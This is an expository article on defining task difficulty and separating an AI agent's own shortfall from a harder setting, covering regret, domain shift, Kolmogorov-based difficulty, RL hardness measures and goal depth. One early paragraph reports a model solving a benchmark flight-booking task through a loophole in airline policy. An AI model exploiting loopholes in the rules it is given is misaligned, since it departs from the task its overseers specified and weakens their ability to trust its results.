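# Task difficulty and the loss of agent performance in unfamiliar domains

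## What are a task, a domain and a performance score?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions towards a goal. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that books flights for a user. Agents often score worse in settings that differ from the one in which they learned. The new setting may contain harder tasks, on which any agent would do worse, or tasks of similar difficulty in a form this agent is not prepared for. We cannot identify the cause from the score alone. Separating the two causes requires a few definitions, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward.

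### The parts of a task

A language model cannot act on its own. It needs software, called a scaffold or harness, to supply tools, memory and repeated turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) therefore treats the agent under test as the model and harness together. Let $i$ denote such an agent.

The environment $E=(S,A,T)$ consists of the states $S$ the agent can meet, the actions $A$ it can take, and the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maintenance robot and a faulty machine. Each state specifies the robot's position and the machine's condition. The robot's goal is to repair the machine or, failing that, to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal is thus a condition on courses of events, and $g$ can stand for the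 set of those that satisfy it.

Adding a scoring function $u$ to $E$ and $g$ gives a task, $x=(E,g,u)$, where $u$ assigns a number to each completed run. In the simplest case, $u$ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Hartmann and Koller (2024), in *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, specify separately two items that are included in $E$ here: the agent's starting state and an observation function, which determines how much of the state the agent can see.

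The scoring rule has its own letter because it can be flawed even when the rest of the task is not. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in a benchmark by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The evaluation counted this as a failure, although Anthropic judged the result better for the customer than the expected one.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. We write it as $\pi(a\mid h,g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the goal $g$ and the history $h$ of observations and actions so far.

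A domain is a family of tasks that share an environment, a subject matter or a way of interacting. We write it as a probability distribution $D$ over tasks $x$. A benchmark is a finite sample from this distribution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty from the selection of benchmark questions.

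### Scores and their ceilings

Write $J(\pi,x)$ for the expected score of a policy on a task, that is, its average over many attempts. The attainable maximum is the highest expected score that any policy could reach there:

$$J^*(x)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,x)$$

The maximum achievable score, $J^*(x)$, is often below 1. If the machine is badly broken and the engineer is usually out, even a perfect robot will sometimes fail. Regret is the difference between this maximum and the agent's score, $J^*(x)-J(\pi,x)$. Suppose the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the maintenance robot succeeds 72% of the time. The robot's regret is 0.18. Richens and colleagues divide this difference by the maximum, which gives 0.20.

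There is a second, lower ceiling. An agent may be able to do better than it did in the test, with a clearer prompt, say, or more time. The agent's own maximum is the highest expected score it can reach when well prompted, equipped and motivated:

$$J^{\text{own}}_i(x)=\max_{c}J(\pi_{i,c},x)$$

where $c$ ranges over the conditions of the test and $\pi_{i,c}$ is the policy that agent $i$ follows under them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list many of these conditions under the name of operational context: the form of access to the model, settings such as temperature (which controls how random its output is), auxiliary tools, and the budget of tokens or queries. An evaluator tries a few values of $c$ and so learns a lower bound on the agent's own maximum. That maximum cannot exceed the attainable one, provided that any tools in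 $c$ already count among the actions in $A$. An agent with a tool the environment made no room for is doing a different task.

For a whole domain, the natural score is the average over its tasks, $J(\pi,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[J(\pi,x)]$, and the natural ceiling is the best average that a single policy can reach. This ceiling can be well below the average of the ceilings for the individual tasks. Suppose a door has two levers and the agent gets one pull. The left lever opens the door on half of all days and the right lever on the other half, and the agent can't tell which kind of day it is. Each kind of day has a policy that always succeeds, so the separate ceilings average 1, but no single policy can score above 0.5 over the domain. The ceiling for a domain therefore depends on what the agent can observe.

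### Three ways a setting can change

A domain shift is a change between the conditions an agent learned in, or took its tests in, and those it now faces. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the possible changes by splitting one step of interaction into its factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

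Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. A shift means that at least one factor has changed. A change in the first factor counts only at the start of a run, when the state is not set by the agent's own behaviour. The middle factor belongs to the agent. The same trained policy may choose different actions on other hardware or at lower numerical precision, and Wibowo and colleagues count that as a shift too. The other four factors lie outside the agent and, for most purposes, can be grouped into three kinds, although Wibowo and colleagues divide them more finely.

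The self-driving car in Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supplies an example of each.

- The inputs change. The car drives in another city, or at night in the rain. It starts from unfamiliar places and its cameras deliver unfamiliar images, while the brakes and steering work as they always did.
- The consequences of actions change. The road surface is different, and the same pressure on the brake now produces a longer slide.
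- The goal changes. The passenger wants to go somewhere else, so a route that used to earn full marks earns none.

These kinds differ in how they affect the best available behaviour. Irpan and Song (2019) noted in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that painting new textures over a video game does not change the best action in any situation. Changing the gravity in a robot simulation can change the best action. In many of the standard simulations, the robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, and no single observation reveals how strong gravity is. Because the best action differs between low and high gravity, a policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot be best in both. A policy with memory can infer the gravity from the results of its last few movements, so it can avoid some of the loss that is unavoidable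 without memory.

An agent can't detect every shift by checking whether its inputs look familiar, as an example from Wibowo and colleagues shows. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera. It observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so its starting observations have the same distribution, but almost everything it would infer from them is now false. The agent can detect the change only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

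Success under one kind of shift also does not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues found, in published benchmarks and in their own experiments with small grid worlds, that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component had changed. Tests have not covered the kinds of shift evenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 42 varied the states and 29 the observations, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the consequences of actions. An agent considered robust may therefore have been tested mostly on changes to states and observations.

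### What a success rate leaves out

*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to navigate to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The testers then add 1,000 easy trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If it succeeds in all of these, its success rate rises to 1,050 out of 1,100, or about 95%, although it navigates no better than before. If the testers had instead added 1,000 trials with the reward sealed behind a wall, the rate would have fallen below 5%.

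The rate depends on both the agent and the mix of trials, which is why $D$ appears in $J(\pi,D)$. A weak navigator in easy arenas and a strong one in hard arenas can both score 50%, so the rate alone measures neither an agent's ability nor the difficulty of its arenas.

Holding the mix fixed helps with comparisons but still leaves a lot out. Burnell and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars with similar success rates. One is nearly perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog, while the other copes with any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. Someone choosing between them would want to know about this difference, which the success rates don't show. They then tested how much such detail improves predictions, using 68 agents from a competition based on tests of animal cognition and 99 of its simplest tasks, all of which involved fetching a reward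 in an open arena. Predicting each agent's results on held-out trials from its average success rate was wrong 33.6% of the time. A model that also used the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of or behind the agent was wrong 20.6% of the time.

Language models show the same thing. NIST reports that a group of them averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models tended to get the same result every time they attempted a given question, but results varied a good deal between questions. On the argument problems, results varied more between attempts at the same question and less between questions.

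Even a success rate of zero is ambiguous. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken. For example, the instructions may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader looks in one particular folder. The remedy is a reference solution, a known output that passes every check. It proves that the attainable maximum is above zero, but doesn't show how high it is.

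Subtracting one rate from another does not solve these problems. The usual measure in reinforcement learning is the generalisation gap, $J(\pi,D_{\text{train}})-J(\pi,D_{\text{test}})$. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random can have a gap of zero. They also warn that if the test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks, the gap reflects that difference as well as the agent's failure to transfer what it learned.

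### A parcel robot at two sites

In a hypothetical example, a robot learned to sort parcels at one site and now sorts them at another. Its score is the share of parcels that reach the right bay on time.

| | Robot's score | Score of the best possible policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training site | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| New site | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The right-hand column is below 1 because there are some parcels that no policy can handle. At the training site, these are the few with torn labels. The new site has more torn labels, and some lorries leave before any robot could reach them. The robot also brakes too late on the new site's polished floor, but a policy suited to that floor would brake in time.

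The robot's score has fallen by 0.31. To work out how much of that fall is due to the site and how much is due to the robot, we need the four scores and a rule for dividing the loss, and there is more than one reasonable rule. In real cases, we also have to estimate the scores in the right-hand column, because nobody knows them.

Several groups need the answer, for different reasons. Benchmark designers need it to tell whether a low score is due to the agents or the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft that is part of a broader effort to standardise their practice. A manager deciding whether to deploy the robot needs the 0.49 first, since that is the score the site will get on the first day. She also needs the 0.70, because no retraining will take the robot past it. If 0.70 is too low for the business, the money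 should go on better labels and later lorries. Forecasters of AI capability face the same question over a longer period. Better agents can close the gap between 0.49 and 0.70, but any score above 0.70 requires a change in the site, or in what a robot there can see and do.

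## Can difficulty be defined from the task alone?

If we could define difficulty without reference to any agent, we could measure it at both of the parcel robot's sites in advance. Any drop in the robot's score that the difference in difficulty did not explain would then be due to its failure to adapt. Two fields have produced candidate definitions. Algorithmic information theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reinforcement learning has "hardness" measures, which bound how much practice an agent needs.

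### Long descriptions and easy tasks

Write $K(x)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of task $x$, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used this length to average an agent's score over all computable tasks:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}J(\pi,x)$$

Legg and Hutter's measure of an agent's intelligence halves a task's weight for each extra bit of description. They did not set out to measure task difficulty, but Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, showed that if we read $K(x)$ as difficulty, easy tasks carry more weight than difficult ones. A tester would normally want hard tasks to count for at least as much as easy ones.

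A more basic objection is that a task can require a long description and still be easy. Suppose an environment has thousands of intricate rules but rewards every action. Its $K(x)$ is large, yet no agent can fail. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives a less extreme example, in which an environment emits a patternless stream of bits and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The stream has no short description, but copying each bit is about as simple as a policy can be.

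Description length measures difficulty better when the task and its solution are the same thing, which is not the case for interactive tasks. In the C-test, people continue a series of letters, and the program that generates the series is also the answer. The difficulty of each series is computed from a version of description length that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo reports that in preliminary experiments, people did worse as the computed difficulty rose, and hardly anyone solved series above a difficulty of about 8.

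The two lengths are still related. For an episode of $t$ steps, Hernández-Orallo proves that the shortest optimal policy is at most $K(x)+K(t)$ bits long, plus a constant, because a program that contains a description of the task can simulate every possible course of action and pick the best. So a task with a short description never needs a long policy. But such a program may take impractically long to run. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and a short program that searched every line of play would play perfectly, given unlimited time. Chess is still hard, so a usable definition of difficulty has to be based on the policy instead of the task, and it has to include the computation the policy requires.

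### The shortest policy that is good enough

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, builds such a definition in four steps.

He begins with a tolerance, because a question like "how difficult is Pac-Man?" has no answer until someone states how many points are enough. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, the acceptable policies are those that come within $\epsilon$ of the attainable maximum:

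$$\mathcal{A}_\epsilon(x)=\{\pi: J(\pi,x)\ge J^*(x)-\epsilon\}$$

The choice of $\epsilon$ can change what kind of solution a task requires. In one study, researchers showed a dolphin two quantities, such as two panels of dots, and rewarded it for choosing the smaller. Hernández-Orallo wrote a program that does this without counting. It picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per panel, 74.6% with 10, and 57.5% with one. Many animal studies accept 80% as success, so the 100-point program would pass, but it would fail if the threshold were 95%.

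The second step is to take the shortest acceptable policy, with length $L(\pi)$ in bits. This is Kolmogorov complexity again, but applied to the solution.

The third step adds running time. Suppose a solver knows nothing and has to try programs in order of length. It must try roughly $2^{L(\pi)}$ of them before it reaches $\pi$. If each trial takes $S(\pi,x)$ computing steps, the search takes about $2^{L(\pi)}\cdot S(\pi,x)$ steps, and the binary logarithm of that is $L(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,x)$. On this scale, lengthening the policy by one bit adds as much as doubling its running time. The idea comes from Leonid Levin's universal search of 1973, which tries all programs and gives shorter ones more running time.

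The last step is verification. When results depend on chance, one good trial proves little, and the solver has to repeat the policy until it is confident that the average clears the threshold. The number of trials needed is approximately

$$B(\pi,x)=\frac{z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi,x)}{\big(J(\pi,x)-(J^*(x)-\epsilon)\big)^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\pi,x)$ is the variance of the policy's score from trial to trial and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A policy that only just clears the threshold takes many trials to confirm. Putting the steps together gives the difficulty:

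$$h_\epsilon(x)=\min_{\pi\in\mathcal{A}_\epsilon(x)}\big[L(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,x)+\log_2 B(\pi,x)\big]$$

Two policies from Hernández-Orallo's invented examples show how the terms trade off. Suppose the attainable maximum is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the required confidence is 95%.

| | Careful policy | Rough policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on every trial | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Length | 10 bits | 5 bits |
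| Computing steps per trial | 200 | 100 |
| Trials needed to verify | 4 | 93 |
| Total | 10 + log₂(200 × 4) = 19.6 | 5 + log₂(100 × 93) = 18.2 |

Neither policy's score varies, so the formula for $B$ alone would require no trials. Hernández-Orallo starts every count with one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which keeps the search from relying on the first result alone. The difficulty of the task is the smaller total, 18.2, or about 300,000 computing steps. Without the verification term, the rough policy's total would be six bits lower than the other policy's. Its score is only slightly above the threshold, so it takes more trials to verify, and this reduces the difference to about one and a half bits. If we raise the threshold to 0.6, the rough policy is no longer acceptable and the difficulty rises to about 20, although nothing in the environment has changed.

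Difficulty also depends on where we measure the tolerance from. Hernández-Orallo first measures it from a perfect score of 1 and later from the best achievable score, as in the formulas above. At the parcel robot's new site, no policy can score above 0.70. If "acceptable" means at least 0.80, there are no acceptable policies and the difficulty is infinite. If it means within 0.10 of the ceiling, a policy that scores 0.60 is acceptable. Measuring from the ceiling also makes a task where every action fails as easy as one where every action succeeds, since any policy reaches the maximum. This is the right behaviour for separating hard tasks from tasks with low ceilings, though it looks odd. It also means we learn little from a difficulty figure unless the ceiling is reported next to it.

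The definition works for families of problems but breaks down for a single problem. Most people would call the division 1252/626 harder than 6/3, but if a task consists of only one of them, the shortest acceptable policy for either is "answer 2". A memorized answer stops being the shortest policy only when the task can produce many different divisions. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines a problem's difficulty relative to a family, using the simplest policies for the whole family at increasingly strict tolerances. The difficulty is set by the first of these policies that also solves the problem. A problem that resembles nothing else in its family counts as hard because only a policy for a very strict tolerance would cover it. For a small fixed benchmark whose answers have leaked, the simplest acceptable policy may be a list of the answers.

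Hernández-Orallo himself raises the remaining counterexample, an environment that gives a reward of 0 or 0.6 at random whatever the agent does, so every policy averages 0.3. If the threshold is just below 0.3, verifying that a policy meets it takes an enormous number of trials, so the formula returns a high difficulty even though any policy would succeed. He replies that a searcher can't know this and would have to run the trials anyway. This is a fair defence of the formula as a measure of search effort, but a weaker one if the formula is meant to measure how likely an agent is to fail.

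### What cannot be computed, and what replaces it

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever without any sign of whether they will stop. Counting computing steps helps because the search can then cut off slow programs. Hernández-Orallo proves that his version of the search ends in finite time if some computable policy reaches the maximum score and the searcher already knows that maximum. If the target is higher than any policy can reach, the search never stops. Calculating difficulty therefore requires knowing the attainable maximum, which nobody knows in real cases.

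A finite search can still take far too long. Hernández-Orallo quotes an estimate that the C-test's method needed more than 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. He thinks a test that stops at policies of 200 bits would be more than sufficient, because searching a space of that size without prior knowledge is already so hard, but a modern neural network takes up billions of bits. For the tasks people now give to AI agents, the definition gives difficulty a meaning but no practical way to measure it.

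Researchers use several substitutes. One is to treat the best policy found so far as an upper bound on difficulty, though this bound drops whenever someone finds a simpler solution, even though the task is no easier. Another is to sample many policies written in a small programming language and look at how score varies with policy length, as Hernández-Orallo did for simple artificial worlds called cellular automata. He warns against relying on the single best policy in the sample. In one of his illustrations, the top-scoring policy has a complexity of 30, but policies of complexity 14 do almost as well. A third is to fix the kind of solver, usually a neural network, and measure how big it has to be to solve the task.

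### Complexity in the domain and in the agent

The third approach appears in work for a US defence research programme on AI systems in novel situations. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, divide a domain's complexity into two parts. The intrinsic part exists whether or not an agent is present, and covers the objects, rules and interactions in the environment and the paths that lead to a solution. The extrinsic part depends on the agent's scoring rule, possible goals and plans, and physical and mental skills. For example, a large rock in the path is part of the environment, but whether it matters depends on whether the agent is a bulldozer or a robot vacuum cleaner.

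Within the intrinsic part, a richer environment does not necessarily make a task harder. Chess has few kinds of object and a city street has thousands, yet driving one yard forward is far easier than beating a good chess player. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but the maze gets easier to solve if the boulder blocks a wrong turn. Doctor and colleagues propose measuring dimensionality (the number of states, actions or features), sparsity (the rarity of successful paths) and heterogeneity (the variety of situations that need different handling). In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) keep all three properties, rename heterogeneity "diversity", and apply them to case studies.

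An underwater robot shows why these counts can matter in practice. In its simulator, the robot's perceptions changed only when something relevant had changed in the world. In the sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same state. The robot's software kept reporting discrepancies and replanning, which could make the robot freeze or drift off course. Its engineers fixed this by grouping similar readings. According to Doctor and colleagues, almost any task would have failed before the fix, so the problem lay in the domain and not in a particular goal.

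However, the line between intrinsic and extrinsic is less firm than it looks. Doctor and colleagues note that the driving task becomes trivial if the available commands include "move forward 1 yard". In their scheme and in the definitions used here, the list of commands is part of the environment. But a language model's commands come from its scaffold, so a developer who rewrites the scaffold changes the "agent-independent" complexity of every task the agent meets.

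Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, start from the agent's side. They avoid choosing a tolerance by adding up the size of the smallest sufficient policy over every possible score:

$$C(x)=\int_{V_{\min}}^{V_{\max}}L^*(V)\,dV$$

Here $L^*(V)$ is the length of the shortest policy that reaches score $V$. They approximate it by training a large random population of neural networks of different sizes for the same amount of time and fitting a line that relates size to score. Unlike Hernández-Orallo's definition, theirs leaves out the effort of finding the policy. They argue that this effort can be ignored if the search procedure is the same everywhere.

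The measure passed several plausibility checks. Among five datasets, it ranked CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the most complex. The least complex was Cartpole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The measure rose when the researchers added classes to a photograph task and when they increased the force of each push in Cartpole from 1 to 20. The Cartpole result makes sense because agents usually fail by over-correcting. The measure also agreed with an estimate based on the information content of the images, although the paper reports adding 3.32 bits for the CIFAR-100 labels, which is the base-2 logarithm of 10, not 100.

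Two details of Pereyda and Holder's method matter more for whether difficulty can be defined independently of the solver. For consistency, they turned Cartpole into a classification problem, with a trained agent supplying the correct answers. The networks therefore had to imitate an existing solution, which is a different task from discovering one. Pereyda and Holder also tested whether the results depended on the choice of agents, by comparing the complexity ranking implied by each single network with the overall measure. The similarity was never below 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that network size has little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't show whether a different kind of solver would change it, since every agent in the population was a neural network trained in the same way.

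Doctor and colleagues used the same idea to study a change of domain. They trained a deep Q-learning agent, a neural network that learns the value of each action, on Cartpole with one gravity setting and tested it with another. For each change in gravity, they recorded the fewest network layers the agent needed to keep the pole up for 100 seconds (half the full score) and for 200 seconds (the full score). The full score required more layers than half, and the difference was larger when gravity had increased than when it had decreased, so the size of the change alone does not determine how hard it is to cope with.

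The layer count has two possible explanations. Balancing a pole may be harder in strong gravity for any agent, or it may be no harder, and a network trained in weak gravity may need spare capacity to cope with conditions it never practised in. Because the training and test settings differ, the layer count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Networks both trained and tested in strong gravity would provide the missing comparison. If they also need many layers, the task is harder, but if they don't, the extra layers were needed because strong gravity was unfamiliar.

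### Hardness measures in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning theorists measure a task's difficulty by how much experience an agent needs to learn it. They usually model the task as a Markov decision process, an environment whose current state contains everything needed to predict the next one. Three of their measures are common.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced the diameter in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest, and compute its expected number of steps. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

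$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}[\tau(s\to s'\mid\pi)]$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps taken. In a corridor of ten rooms where each attempted move succeeds half of the time, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the diameter is 9/0.5 = 18. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved that over $n$ steps the accumulated regret of any learner must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{D|S||A|n}$.

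The mixing time measures how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. If an agent follows policy $\pi$ for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state usually settles to a fixed distribution $d_\pi$. The mixing time is the first moment at which the agent's position is close to that distribution from every starting state:

$$t_{\text{mix}}(\pi)=\min\Big\{t:\max_s\big\|P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)-d_\pi\big\|_{TV}\le\tfrac14\Big\}$$

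Here $P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)$ is the distribution over states after $t$ steps from $s$, and the double bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. When the mixing time is long, an agent has to watch a policy for a long time before it can judge how good the policy is. The formula contains a policy, so the mixing time depends on the policy as well as the environment.

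The third measure looks at how costly and how visible mistakes are. The suboptimality gap of an action is the return lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, $\Delta(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return after taking action $a$ there. The measure is the sum of the reciprocals over all the actions that are not optimal:

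$$\sum_{s,a:\,\Delta(s,a)>0}\frac{1}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

An agent needs a number of trials proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ to tell apart two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$. Each trial of the worse action loses $\Delta$, so the total loss is proportional to $1/\Delta$, which is why the sum uses the reciprocal of each gap. A gap of 0.5 contributes 2 to the sum, and a gap of 0.01 contributes 100.

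These measures behave very differently on the task that rewards every action. All its gaps are zero, so the third sum is empty and the task correctly counts as trivially easy. But its diameter can be as large as we like, because the diameter ignores rewards. The diameter is the same for an agent already on the winning square as for one that has to cross the whole map.

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, surveyed this theory and tested the measures. They distinguished the difficulty of visiting all the relevant states from the difficulty of estimating, from limited data, which policy is best. They then changed small environments step by step, for example by adding states or making actions less reliable, and compared the measures with the regret that well-tuned agents accumulated. The diameter tracked the difficulty of visiting states. The environmental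 value norm, which measures how much the value of the next state varies by chance, tracked the difficulty of estimation. None of the measures they computed captured both.

These were mostly tabular agents, which keep a separate entry for each state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that has to recognise states from its inputs. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) tested whether the measures still work for deep agents, using Pharos, a new software library that lets researchers vary an environment's structure and presentation separately. The study presented the same decision process to agents either as a list of numbers describing the state or as an image. The diameter and the gaps are identical in both cases, because the states, actions and rewards are the same, but the agents' performance could be very different. The measures were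 somewhat informative, but on their own they predicted the results of deep agents poorly. The study calls the missing factor representation hardness, which is the difficulty of extracting the state from the observations.

The diameter and the gaps are reasonable measures of difficulty for a learner that is given the state. But they stay the same under the kind of shift, described earlier, in which only the inputs change, so they can't capture one of the most common reasons trained agents fail in new settings.

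### The effective horizon

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares theoretical measures of difficulty with the actual results of two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. The comparison covers 155 environments without randomness, drawn from Atari, other video games and grid worlds. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built the full table of states for each environment so that they could calculate the measures exactly. Earlier theoretical bounds did not match up well with which environments the algorithms learned.

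A much simpler property tracked the deep algorithms' performance. In some games, the best action is also the one that would lead to the best average result if the agent played at random from then on. The deep algorithms tended to succeed in those games and to fail in the others.

The effective horizon turns this property into a number. Consider a simple procedure for an environment with $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps. At each step, the agent tries every sequence of $k$ actions, continues each with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this $m$ times, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. There are $A^k$ sequences, $m$ repetitions, $T$ decisions and at most $T$ steps per run, so the procedure uses at most

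$$T^2A^k m=T^2A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

steps. Let $m_k$ be the smallest number of repetitions with which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half of the time. The effective horizon is then

$$H=\min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k)$$

Roughly, it is the number of moves an agent has to look ahead when it judges the resulting positions by random play.

Take two games with four actions and episodes of 100 steps. In the first, coins lie everywhere, and one move of lookahead with 16 random continuations is enough to find the best action. Its effective horizon is 1 + log₄16 = 3, and the procedure needs at most 640,000 steps. The second is a combination lock, where only one sequence of ten moves opens the door and nothing else earns any reward. Random play almost never opens it, the effective horizon is about 10, and the cost is around 10 billion steps. Looking at the length of the episodes would not have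 distinguished the two games. (The lock also has a large goal depth, the number of sub-goals that must be achieved in order.)

Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and DQN more closely than earlier bounds on all four criteria that Laidlaw and his co-authors used. The effective horizon also predicted the effects of two interventions that the older bounds could not handle: adding rewards for intermediate progress, and replacing random play with a pre-trained policy. Every environment in this first study was deterministic, although the researchers later extended the analysis to environments that involve chance. Each environment also had to be small enough to build a complete table of its states, so the effective horizon cannot be calculated directly for most of the work that language-model agents do.

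If the second intervention, replacing random play with a trained policy, shortens the effective horizon, then the horizon depends on the agent as well as the game. The combination lock has a horizon of about 10 for an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random, but close to 1 for an agent that has already read the combination.

### What each definition assumes about the solver

Hernández-Orallo's definition assumes a programming language for writing the policies. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, under which changing the language alters the Kolmogorov complexity of every object by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. The constant hardly matters for very long policies, but the example above compared totals of 19.6 and 18.2, and a translator could easily take thousands of bits. In a language with a built-in chess engine,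 a one-line program can play excellent chess. Legg and Hutter's weighting is even more sensitive to the choice of language, because adding a constant to $K$ multiplies the weight by a factor. A difference of 10 bits changes a task's weight about a thousandfold. Hernández-Orallo points out that the formula can produce practically any performance measure, depending on the choice of reference machine.

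The other measures make their assumptions elsewhere.

| Measure | What one has to fix about the solver |
| --- | --- |
| Shortest acceptable policy | The programming language, and a blind search through its programs |
| Smallest sufficient network | The type of network and the way of training it |
| Diameter, suboptimality gaps | Nothing in the formula, but the link to learning speed assumes that the solver can identify each state |
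| Mixing time | The policy that the solver follows |
| Effective horizon | The policy from which the solver starts exploring |

The diameter and the gaps come closest to defining difficulty from the task alone, but the Pharos results show that they predict little about solvers that have to work out the state for themselves. The effective horizon predicts better, but it depends on the solver's starting policy. None of these measures is both solver-free and predictive, though such a measure may still be possible. This is one reason many researchers estimate difficulty from agents' results, or relative to what an agent met in training.

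An assumption about the solver does less harm when we compare two tasks, as long as it is the same for both. For the parcel robot, we could use its own control software as the language for both sites and accept any policy within 0.10 of each site's ceiling. If the shortest acceptable program for the new site differs from the old one only in its braking distance, the two sites are about equally difficult, and the robot's larger regret at the new site (0.21, against 0.15 where it trained) points to a lack of preparation. If an acceptable program for the new site needs a long additional routine for half-legible labels, the new site is harder for every robot that runs this software. The two sites might still be equally easy for a robot with a built-in label reader.

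## How do goal complexity, environment and best achievable performance fit together?

Kolmogorov complexity, the diameter and the effective horizon each reduce a task to a single number. Richens and colleagues separate three quantities: how many steps a goal has, how often the best possible policy would achieve it in a given environment, and what share of that success rate an agent reaches. They study what an agent must know about its environment rather than difficulty itself, but their definitions give the clearest formal account of how the three relate.

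### Environments, goals and bounded agents

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

A basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions and when the agent must reach one of them: now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also allow several alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, each with three sub-goals. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, so the robot's goal has depth 3.

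With the environment fixed, write $J(\pi,g)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves goal $g$, and $J^*(g)$ for the attainable maximum. A bounded goal-conditioned agent is one whose policy satisfies

$$J(\pi,g)\ge(1-\delta)\,J^*(g)\quad\text{for every goal } g \text{ of depth at most } n$$

Here $\delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest relative regret the agent may have on any of these goals. If $\delta=0$, the agent matches the best policy on all of them. The condition covers every goal, so an agent that does well on a thousand goals but always fails at one achievable goal has $\delta=1$. The required score on a goal falls with the best achievable score, so the condition doesn't penalise the agent merely because no policy could achieve the goal reliably.

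### How small errors compound

Suppose a goal has $n$ independent sub-goals, the best policy achieves each with probability $p^*$, and the agent achieves each with probability $p$. Their success rates on the whole goal are $(p^*)^n$ and $p^n$, so the agent's relative regret is

$$\delta=1-\left(\frac{p}{p^*}\right)^n$$

With $p^*=0.99$ and $p=0.95$, this gives:

| Goal depth | Best policy succeeds | Agent succeeds | δ |
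| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 0.34 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.87 |
| 200 | 13% | less than 0.01% | more than 0.999 |

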